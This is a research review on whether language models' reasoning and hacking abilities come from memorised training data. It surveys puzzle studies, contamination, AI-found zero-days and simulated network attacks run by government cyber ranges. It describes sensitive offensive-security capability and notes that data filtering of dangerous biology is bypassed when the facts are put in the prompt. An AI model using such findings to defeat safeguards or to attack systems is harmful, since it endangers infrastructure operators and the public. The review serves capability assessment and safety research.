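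Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, argued from more than a thousand experiments that emergent abilities are not really new. They attributed them to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, in which a model works out what to do from the instructions and examples in its prompt. On this account, a model that answers questions about social situations is using in-context learning and has not developed a separate understanding of social life.

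*New Study Confirms Large Language Models Pose No Existential Risk* (Jenkins, 2024) reports that Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author of the study, said it showed that fears of a model "going rogue" and doing something innovative and dangerous were unfounded. Iryna Gurevych, who led the team, was more careful. She said there was no evidence for the emergence of complex thinking skills linked to particular threats, but that this did not mean AI posed no threat, and she recommended research on misuse.

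The experiments only weakly support the safety claim, because even if in-context learning explains an ability, we still don't know how far in-context learning can go. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes it as inferring new patterns and concepts from the prompt alone, which is much of what an agent has to do in an unfamiliar network. The survey also cites evidence that the skill is fragile. When researchers abruptly switched a model's training to another language, in-context learning collapsed almost entirely within the first 2,000 training steps, although the model was learning the new language normally.

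The need for explicit instructions also does little to reduce the danger from a human attacker, who can supply them. The study appeared in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1-preview, so it could not cover models trained by trial and error to reason at length. According to Jenkins's article, models are highly unlikely to develop complex reasoning skills. That forecast now looks wrong, given the mathematical results of 2026.

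### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The next big argument was about models trained to reason before answering. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

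On every puzzle, accuracy declined as the puzzle grew, then dropped to about zero. As the models approached that point, they wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of room left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help with the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle.

The models also failed after very different numbers of moves in different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, where the three-pair version needs 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so few appeared in the models' training data. Such dependence on training data would support the sceptical argument, but nobody has checked the data.

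In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely with Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) made three main objections. First, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models down for failing impossible puzzles. Second, models sometimes stopped early because writing out every move would take too long, and some answers included this explanation. Third, when Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves rather than a list of moves, several models solved the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi with high accuracy. He admitted that he had run too few trials for good statistics.

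In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest towers but defended the rest. With eight disks, the solution has 255 moves, and models typically made their first mistake after about 40. Lack of space does not explain the failure, because the whole solution would take about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate of ten per move, and the models had up to 64,000.

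An independent replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), supported parts of both positions. When Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, it still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. In River Crossing, however, the model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, provided a solution existed.

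That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because with a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back until everyone is over. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. So the original study was wrong about the large River Crossing puzzles, but right that these models struggled when a puzzle left little room for error.

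Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models write programs because a standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is probably in the training data, and reproducing it would not show that a model can reason. That rule makes sense for studying how a model reasons, but an attacker has no reason to follow it. However, there is no standard program for working out how an unfamiliar plant operates, so success with tools on a textbook puzzle is not much evidence about infrastructure either.

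Later work suggests that the collapse is not a fixed limit. Models solved a million-step Tower of Hanoi by voting, and Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could keep a running total through a very long series of additions. Neither study repeated the original test on a 2026 model working alone, so we don't know how large a puzzle would make such a model fail.

### Tracing answers to documents

All of these experiments use a model's mistakes to infer what it has learned. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes, Bae et al., 2024) looks at the training text instead. The researchers used Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (weights) and examined 2.5 billion tokens of their training text. For each document, they estimated influence, which is roughly how much more or less likely the model would be to give a particular answer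 if that document had counted for more in training.

They compared factual questions with three kinds of simple mathematical problem, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. For a factual question, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question relied on a mostly different set of documents. For the mathematical problems, the influential documents usually did not contain the answer. The same documents tended to matter for many problems of the same kind, whatever the numbers, and often showed how to do the calculation in formulas or code.

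Ruis and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models were drawing a general method from many documents that demonstrate similar reasoning, rather than looking up answers. This supports a weaker version of the recombination premise and undermines the stronger one. The models depended on their training data, but they took from it a procedure that they could apply to numbers they had not seen.

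The same difference matters for an attack. To give the layout of a particular substation, a model needs information about that substation in its training data or prompt, but to work out from a drawing which breaker supplies which line, it needs only to have been trained on examples of people reasoning about circuits. However, Ruis and colleagues tested much easier problems, and only on two models, neither trained by trial and error to reason at length. They also estimated each document's influence rather than measuring it directly, because retraining a model thousands of times with and without each document would take far too much computation.

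### Changing the training data

Researchers who train their own models can control exactly what the models have seen. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes an artificial environment in which researchers trained models from scratch to solve abstract problems step by step, then tested them on problems that differed in task type, length and question format. The models did well on problems like those in their training and poorly on problems that differed more. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, the range of material a model learned from.

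The experiment is better controlled than any test of a commercial model because its training data is fully known. But a model trained on only a few artificial tasks has had little chance to learn what different tasks have in common, whereas a large commercial model has seen mathematics, programs and arguments in thousands of forms. The result shows that step-by-step training does not automatically produce a general skill, but leaves open whether much wider training would. The experiment did not test any large model, including those from 2026.

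Other researchers have tried to teach the general part of reasoning directly. They first train a network on procedural data, which is text generated by a simple algorithm, such as strings from an artificial language or sequences to be copied, and contains no facts about the world. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of procedural data improve particular reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests larger models and finds that starting with such data helps them learn afterwards from ordinary language, program code and mathematics. Some of what a model needs for reasoning can therefore come from material unrelated to the subject it later reasons about, which makes it harder to infer a model's limits from a list of the subjects in its training text.

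*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, took the opposite approach, removing documents about dangerous biology from the training text and then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The resulting models did much worse than unfiltered ones on dangerous biology and equally well on other subjects. The effect also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

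But when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use it. Filtering had left them without the facts, but they could still reason with facts of that kind.

This is the most direct test so far of the idea that missing training data makes a model harmless. Filtering removed knowledge from the models' training text but did not stop them from using that knowledge when it was in the prompt. If the same holds for industrial systems, a model that has never read about a certain controller would do badly from memory but much better with the manufacturer's manual in its prompt. However, the models in the study were small, and the tests asked questions about biology. Finding the right manual, understanding it and acting on it in an operating industrial plant takes more steps than answering a question about a passage in the prompt.

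### Does reinforcement learning add new reasoning?

The third route is practice by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it better at choosing among the ones it already had.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The trained models were clearly better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely without creating new ones, whereas training on worked solutions from a stronger model could add new reasoning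 patterns.

Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts scored about the same on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, when both could spend the same number of tokens. The reasoning models scored higher on the newer AIME 2024 competition problems, and by a wider margin on AIME 2025. This widening gap could mean that reasoning training helps more on harder problems, or that the older problems had leaked into the training data and both kinds of model remembered them. The reasoning models also did better on puzzles of medium difficulty.

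Two papers challenged Yue and colleagues. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained models still outperformed the original models. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argued that earlier experiments had ended training too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, and it learned to solve some that the original model never solved, however many attempts it was given.

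Differences in the length of training probably explain some of the disagreement. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained two small models to copy worked solutions from a stronger model, which raised their average scores on six tests by about 11 and 19 percentage points. A short period of reinforcement learning then added only about two points to each. This fits the view of Yue and colleagues for short training, but it is not evidence about the much longer training that leading developers now use.

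For attacks on infrastructure, whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning matters only for steps that the original model could never have got right. Even if it creates nothing new and only raises the success rate on each step from 50% to 95%, a 32-step plan with no retries goes from almost no chance of success to about one in five. An attacker on a live network can't make 256 attempts at every step and keep the best one, so a model that usually gets a step right the first time is far more dangerous than one that sometimes does.

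### Unpublished mathematics

Another way to get away from the training data is to test models on unpublished problems. This also avoids contamination, which is easy to cause and hard to detect in familiar tests. The AIME results may reflect such contamination. People scored higher on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, but the models scored lower, as they would if the 2024 problems had been in their training data.

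Wang and colleagues measured how much contamination can raise test scores by training a small model on worked solutions that included half of the questions in each of six tests. Its average score rose from 38.4% to 47.2%. At first, the better detection methods could identify which questions the model had seen. After the model went through some reinforcement learning on other questions, these methods did worse, although its score remained inflated. When the researchers instead trained an advanced reasoning model on worked test solutions as the last step of its training, most methods did no better than guessing. A clean result from a contamination check is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model has not seen the test.

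FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, relies on keeping its problems private. Mathematicians write new problems whose answers a computer can check, and those in Tier 4, the hardest group, are meant to be research projects in their own right. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the technology outlet QbitAI, the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when it appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no model had solved before. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), had corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. These corrections matter, but they can't account for the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

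OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, so unpublished problems may still have been seen by the developer. The computer also checks only the final answer, which a model may reach by a lucky guess or a flawed argument. Tier 4 results are good evidence that models can find correct answers to new and very hard questions, but weaker evidence that every step of their reasoning was sound.

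In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, along with an article, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, whoever or whatever wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new.

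The remaining manuscripts have no such guarantee. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), from The Next Web, reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. The release's most ambitious claims include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects. Mathematicians have had hardly any time to examine the collection, and the number of finished manuscripts does not show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

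Even so, the formally checked results are hard to reconcile with the sceptical argument. A new theorem with a valid proof cannot be a copy of something in the training data. It may still be a recombination of known methods, but then recombination is enough to produce new mathematics, and the argument's third premise, that recombination cannot substitute for open-ended reasoning, fails at least in this domain.

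Practice is also easiest to arrange in mathematics, because a computer can check millions of attempts and the prompt can contain all the necessary facts. A model that is very good at mathematical deduction may still be bad at guessing why a pump has stopped responding.

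## Experiments on whether hacking skill is remembered or worked out

Breaking into a program takes more guesswork than proving a theorem, because a hacker has to suspect a weakness before there is anything to prove. But the result is easy to check, since an attack on a test program either works or fails. Hacking is therefore a good subject for experiments on reasoning, provided that they can rule out contamination (the model having seen the answers in training).

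### Why a solved puzzle may show only memory

Cybench is a widely used collection of hacking puzzles (CTFs). In one of them, the solver receives an encrypted message and a short program that encrypts text, and has to recover the original message. A model scores the same whether it works out how to reverse the program or remembers a published solution.

In *OpenAnt*, a paper about their own flaw-finding system, Korda and Evron (2026) give two more reasons to distrust public tests. They cite an analysis of programming benchmarks in which models solved leaked problems up to 4.9 times as often as problems that had not leaked. They also point out that a well-known collection of more than 80,000 test programs includes the type of flaw in the file names, so a model can answer without reading the code.

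Stronger models still rely on recall at times. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in a footnote to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that when the company's researchers asked the model to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs that other people had published.

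### Rewriting the puzzle and keeping the solution

If a model solves a puzzle by recognising its text, changing the text should lower its success rate. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock et al., 2026) tested this with Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites a puzzle's program without changing what the program does, so the original solution still works. The researchers made 23 altered versions of each of 16 Python puzzles from Cybench and a similar collection, Intercode.

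They then ran 13 configurations of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each configuration attempted every version five times, with a limit of 200,000 tokens per attempt. Each figure in the table covers 1,040 attempts, except in the last row, which gives a range.

| Change to the program | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- |
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
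| Irrelevant comments added | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditions added | 95.1% |
| Unused functions added | 94.3% |
| Loops that never run added | 88.5% |
| All four additions, in smaller amounts | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Heavy obfuscation | 28.4% |
| Heavy obfuscation with other changes | 22.9–28.8% |

The heavy obfuscation came from a separate tool that encrypts the text inside a program and compresses the rest, leaving nothing a person could read.

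The results for renaming rule out the simplest kind of memory, in which a model matches a puzzle word for word. The larger drops further down don't clearly support the sceptics, because 97.9% of the failures occurred when the model ran out of tokens, and only 1.1% because it had submitted three wrong answers. With all four additions, the models used their tools about twice as often as on the original puzzles (8,776 calls against 4,440), mostly to search the cluttered program for the lines that mattered. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a larger token budget, so we don't know how many of the failed attempts would have succeeded.

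Honarvar and colleagues compared two of DeepSeek's attempts at the same obfuscated puzzle. In both, DeepSeek quickly identified that the program was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it. One script worked, and the rest of the puzzle was fairly easy. The other had a syntax error, and DeepSeek had used most of its tokens by the time it had a working version, so it failed to solve the puzzle.

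The test has two weaknesses. The puzzles are easy, because the researchers chose ones that models could already solve. Three of them also require little more than running the supplied program, which still works however heavily it is obfuscated. If the models always solved those three, their success rate on the other 13 under heavy obfuscation alone was only about 12%.

The other weakness, which matters more for the sceptical argument, is that rewriting a program doesn't change the idea behind the solution, so a model that has learned from many examples how to undo this kind of encryption can still use that knowledge. Ruis and colleagues found this pattern in simple mathematics, where models had learned a procedure from their training text and applied it to new numbers. Evolve-CTF can therefore show that a model isn't recalling the text of a puzzle, but not that it devised the method. The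 models probably weren't recalling the hidden strings either, because these are the same in every version, and a model that knew them could have submitted them however unreadable the program was.

### Measuring the advantage of having seen the code

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tried to put a number on memory. They define a model's "memorization advantage" as

|p(y|x) − p(y|x′)|

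where x is an input from the training data, y is the correct output, x′ is a similar input that the model has not seen, and p is the probability that the model gives y. The larger the difference, the more the model benefits from having seen x before.

Nobody can calculate this without knowing the training data, so they used a proxy. They altered each input in five steps, for example by renaming more and more of a program's variables, and recorded the biggest drop in performance from one step to the next. They assume that performance drops suddenly on memorised material. In their example, GPT-4o's completion of a Shakespeare poem collapsed after small changes, while its completion of a recent BBC text got worse only gradually.

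The tests covered eight open code models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, on 19 benchmarks. Security tasks had the widest range of scores, from below 0.1 to above 0.8. The low scores all came from CVEFixes, a collection of real flaws and their repairs, where every model scored below 0.1. On the other five security benchmarks, scores were mostly between 0.4 and 0.8. Outside security, typical scores were below 0.3 for summarising code and between 0.4 and 0.7 for writing tests.

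The scores do not establish that the models understood the flaws in CVEFixes and had memorised the rest. Djiré and colleagues warn that a high score can also mean that the model never properly learned the pattern, so any change throws it off. A low score does not rule out memorisation either, because a model may cope with small changes to something it has memorised if the training data contains a great many copies of it.

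The measure seems to detect only some contamination. StarCoder's training data is known to include two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. Its score on APPS was about 0.8, far higher than on other programming benchmarks, but its score on CodeContest did not stand out in the same way.

These models are also much weaker than the ones attackers can now use. Renaming variables often made them misjudge whether code was vulnerable, but it made almost no difference to the larger models in the Evolve-CTF experiment, although the tasks were different. The study is most useful as a warning against assuming that all hacking skills depend equally on training data, because even the same small model can be robust on one security benchmark and brittle on another.

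### Known flaws, with and without the description

An older experiment withheld information instead of altering it. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent on 15 flaws in real open-source software, 14 of them from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The agent consisted of GPT-4 and a 91-line scaffold, and it attacked copies of the software in an isolated environment.

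Given the published description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts, and 40% of all its attempts succeeded. Without the descriptions, it exploited one. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none even with the descriptions.

Most of these flaws, 11 in all, became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. It exploited nine of the 11. However, the agent could search the web, so it may have found instructions for some of the attacks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 could use information in its context than that it could invent an attack.

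Without the descriptions, the agent had to guess the flaw. It identified the right one in five of the 15 cases and exploited only one of those. It took about as many actions as it had with the descriptions, although it had far more to look for. Fang and colleagues suspect that a limited context window was part of the cause, and that better planning and helper agents would have improved its results.

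They put the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for a human expert, and describe both figures as rough estimates.

Published information still helps attackers in 2026. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, point out that a patch guides attackers to the flaw it fixes, which stays open on every machine that hasn't installed the patch. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote exploits for known Linux flaws by itself, one in half a day for under $1,000. That is a large advance on GPT-4, but because the flaws were public, we can't tell from this how much the model remembered.

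### Flaws that nobody had reported

Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the model on zero-days, which have no published reports to remember. This almost rules out memory, but programmers copy code between projects, so a flaw published in one program sometimes survives unnoticed in another, and a model could find it there from memory. Such copies probably account for only a small part of the flaws it found.

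For each search, the researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system without internet access and gave the model a short request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. If the guess was wrong, the model made another.

Before the search, the researchers chose the programs and built the scaffold. Afterwards, they sent the most serious findings to professional testers, who checked them before anyone contacted the software's maintainers. The researchers also concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because an existing tool detects them with almost no false alarms. During the search, according to Carlini and colleagues, the model made almost every find without human intervention after the first request.

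Mythos Preview's best-known find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that would let a remote attacker crash a machine. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing library, cost about $10,000 and uncovered, among others, a 16-year-old flaw that automated testing and human reviewers had missed. Carlini and colleagues think this flaw would be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in software that runs virtual machines but failed to build a working exploit for it.

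In May 2026 Anthropic counted 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

Far fewer of the findings had led to repairs. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes company figures showing that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs. Five months into the programme, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 flaws that maintainers had fixed, 2,096 reports with no confirmed fix, and 245 withdrawn reports. Over 90% of the findings had not reached a maintainer, because people still have to check and report them.

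The headline number therefore rests mostly on the model's own judgement, which has a good record on the findings that people have checked. Those findings may not be typical, since the researchers sent the most serious ones for checking first. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, that something about the data seems "fishy" to him, and he criticises Anthropic for asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic says it is withholding the details because most of the flaws are still open to attack.

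The evidence from Firefox is better. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview found, and Firefox 148 fixed 22 found with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Although Mozilla worked with Anthropic on both searches, it has little reason to fix flaws that don't exist.

Mythos Preview also did far better than Opus 4.6 at turning flaws into attacks. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit from the flaws it had found in one part of Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one from the same flaws 181 times. The target was a test version without some of the browser's usual protections. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for this and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a model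 may not need specific practice in hacking to become good at it, though learning to program well already involves a lot of practice at finding mistakes.

Google has been finding flaws with AI for longer but has reported fewer of them. Its agent Big Sleep is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, the company's team of in-house hackers. By November 2024 it had found a real flaw in the database engine SQLite. Fuzzing, which bombards a program with random or invalid input, had missed the flaw, according to ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*. In August 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had reported its first 20 flaws. The agent finds and reproduces each flaw on its own, and a person verifies it before Google reports it, according to *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (Çelebi, 2025). Google does not seem to have published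 the cost of these searches or a later total.

Another SQLite flaw, which Google announced in July 2025, is weaker evidence of independent discovery. Google says criminals already knew about the flaw and were preparing to use it. Google Cloud says the company found it by combining Big Sleep with information from its threat analysts. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to share details, so it is unclear how much the analysts' information revealed about the flaw.

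Large-scale discovery also began before Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes an account by the security company AISLE, whose system found all twelve zero-days that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced in January 2026. AISLE had reported them the previous autumn and winter.

### Smaller models and the right piece of code

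AISLE also questioned whether these discoveries need a model like Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its researcher Stanislav Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the function containing each one and asked small, cheap models to assess it. All eight models he tried found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

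A reader then objected that one of these models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the function. Fort ran six of the models three times on each version and published the results. The table also shows the grades he had given the same models for their analysis of the OpenBSD flaw.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Reported a flaw in the repaired code | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
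| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | C |
| Codestral | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | F |

In 12 of 18 runs, the models reported a flaw in code where it had already been fixed. A model that reports the flaw whether or not it is there will always be right about the vulnerable code, so the perfect scores in the second column are weak evidence that most of these models can detect it. GPT-OSS-120b is the exception, because it could tell the two versions apart and also worked out the much subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

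Fort tried an exercise that exposes the same habit in more expensive models. A short piece of code from a public benchmark looks like a textbook vulnerability, but following the data through a few lines shows that the program discards the dangerous input before it can do harm. Of the 13 Anthropic models he tested, every one up to Opus 4.5 got it wrong. Opus 4.6 got it right, and Sonnet 4.6 only just did. Several small open models also got it right. The larger models that failed apparently reacted to the code's familiar appearance without tracing what it did, even though the exercise was probably in their training data.

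Giving a model the right function also removes most of the search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this objection and adds that the prompts contained hints. Fort had acknowledged that his experiments did not test discovery from start to finish. AISLE responded with a simple scanner that searches an entire codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model, and that it also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The new bugs are stronger evidence because AISLE knew about the old flaw when it designed the scanner.

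AISLE sells a system of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that the model matters less than the software around it. But others have reached similar conclusions. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how a researcher used a purpose-built workflow to reproduce Anthropic's finds and discover new zero-days with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open model GLM 5.1. Semgrep, another security vendor, reported more mixed results in its comparison, *Needles and haystacks*. On one flaw, the open model Qwen 3.6 matched the best commercial models in six of eight attempts, while DeepSeek missed it five times and gave no answer three times.

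A good scaffold can therefore replace much of a stronger model's ability to find flaws, though this may be less true of building attacks from them. Mythos Preview had overcome a practical obstacle to exploiting the FreeBSD flaw. When Fort described the obstacle to the smaller models, none found the same solution. Several proposed others that looked plausible, but he didn't test them.

### New cases of known mistakes

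A newly discovered security flaw can be a new instance or a new type. A new instance is a familiar kind of mistake in code where nobody had noticed it, and a new type is a kind of mistake that nobody had described before.

Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview relied on well-understood techniques, but that the flaws and some of the ways it combined them were new. One of its exploits linked four flaws in a web browser. PC Gamer's *Defenders finally have a chance to win decisively* reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said an elite human researcher could have found any of Firefox's 271 flaws.

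The model learned these types of flaw from its training data and searched for further examples, which a sceptic can fairly call recombination. But the search took more than matching. The OpenBSD flaw depends on two conditions that seem to exclude each other, and the model had to work out that both could be true at once in this particular program. Reviewers who knew this kind of mistake well had missed it for 27 years.

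The lack of new types of flaw is weak evidence that models can't find them, because the searches weren't designed to look for them. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory errors, which their checking tool could confirm. Korda and Evron built OpenAnt to look for one general pattern, in which outside input reaches a sensitive operation without proper checks. Existing tools might not detect a new type of flaw, and a human reviewer might dismiss a report of one as a mistake.

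Attackers rarely need new types of flaw. Carlini and colleagues point out that most human hackers also reuse known ones. Finding new types would be good evidence of general deductive skill, but an attacker who wants to enter a network needs only one ordinary mistake that its owners have overlooked. For example, an AI system has found a flaw in CryptoLib, NASA's software for protecting communications with spacecraft.

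### When the source code is missing

In nearly all of these searches, the model had the program's source code and a private copy on which to test its guesses. Attackers on a real network often have neither. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five purpose-built web applications with 118 known flaws. The models could use the applications through ordinary accounts but could not see the code. They found 4% to 8% of the flaws, and 10% to 19% when they had standard security tools.

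Some of the shortfall arose because GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three of every five runs. Much of the rest seems to have come from a lack of method, because agents detected more than half of the flaws in each category when the researchers put professional testing procedures into the scaffold. Dahiya and colleagues sell specialised security models and argue that general ones are not good enough, so their low figures need independent confirmation. But the scaffold with testing procedures also worked with Claude and Gemini, and a competent attacker could write a similar one.

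Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview could also analyse programs and build exploits for them without their source code, although it worked offline on copies that it could run as often as needed. Much of the software in industrial equipment is closed-source, and an attacker would first have to obtain a copy, or buy the same device, to work on it in this way.

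## Attacks on simulated corporate and plant networks

Finding a flaw in one program is a small part of attacking a network. An intruder also has to map the machines, gain access to one after another and recognise which of them leads to the target. Much of the public evidence on whether a model can do all of this in order comes from the cyber ranges (simulated networks) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

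### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections of a network. As The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains, the agent starts without login details and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move between sections until it reaches a protected database. AISI counts 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Some steps take place on ordinary IT before the agent reaches the control system.

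Both ranges are easier than most real targets. The attacker starts with access to the network, the networks are small, and AISI planted a route to the goal. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* adds that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). The table lists the two checkpoints separately.

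| Model | Reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Not completed | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first report | Spring 2026 | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, later report | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | No new result |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

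With only ten attempts, the second checkpoint would finish three or more successes ahead more than one time in ten even if the two were equally good at The Last Ones. But the first success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The change for GPT-5.5 is too small to mean anything, and the two figures may describe different versions of the model. The chart of the May results labels it GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

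AISI does not seem to have published results for GPT-6 Astra or any later model on these two ranges, so the best public result on its industrial range is still three successes in ten attempts, by a model from spring 2026.

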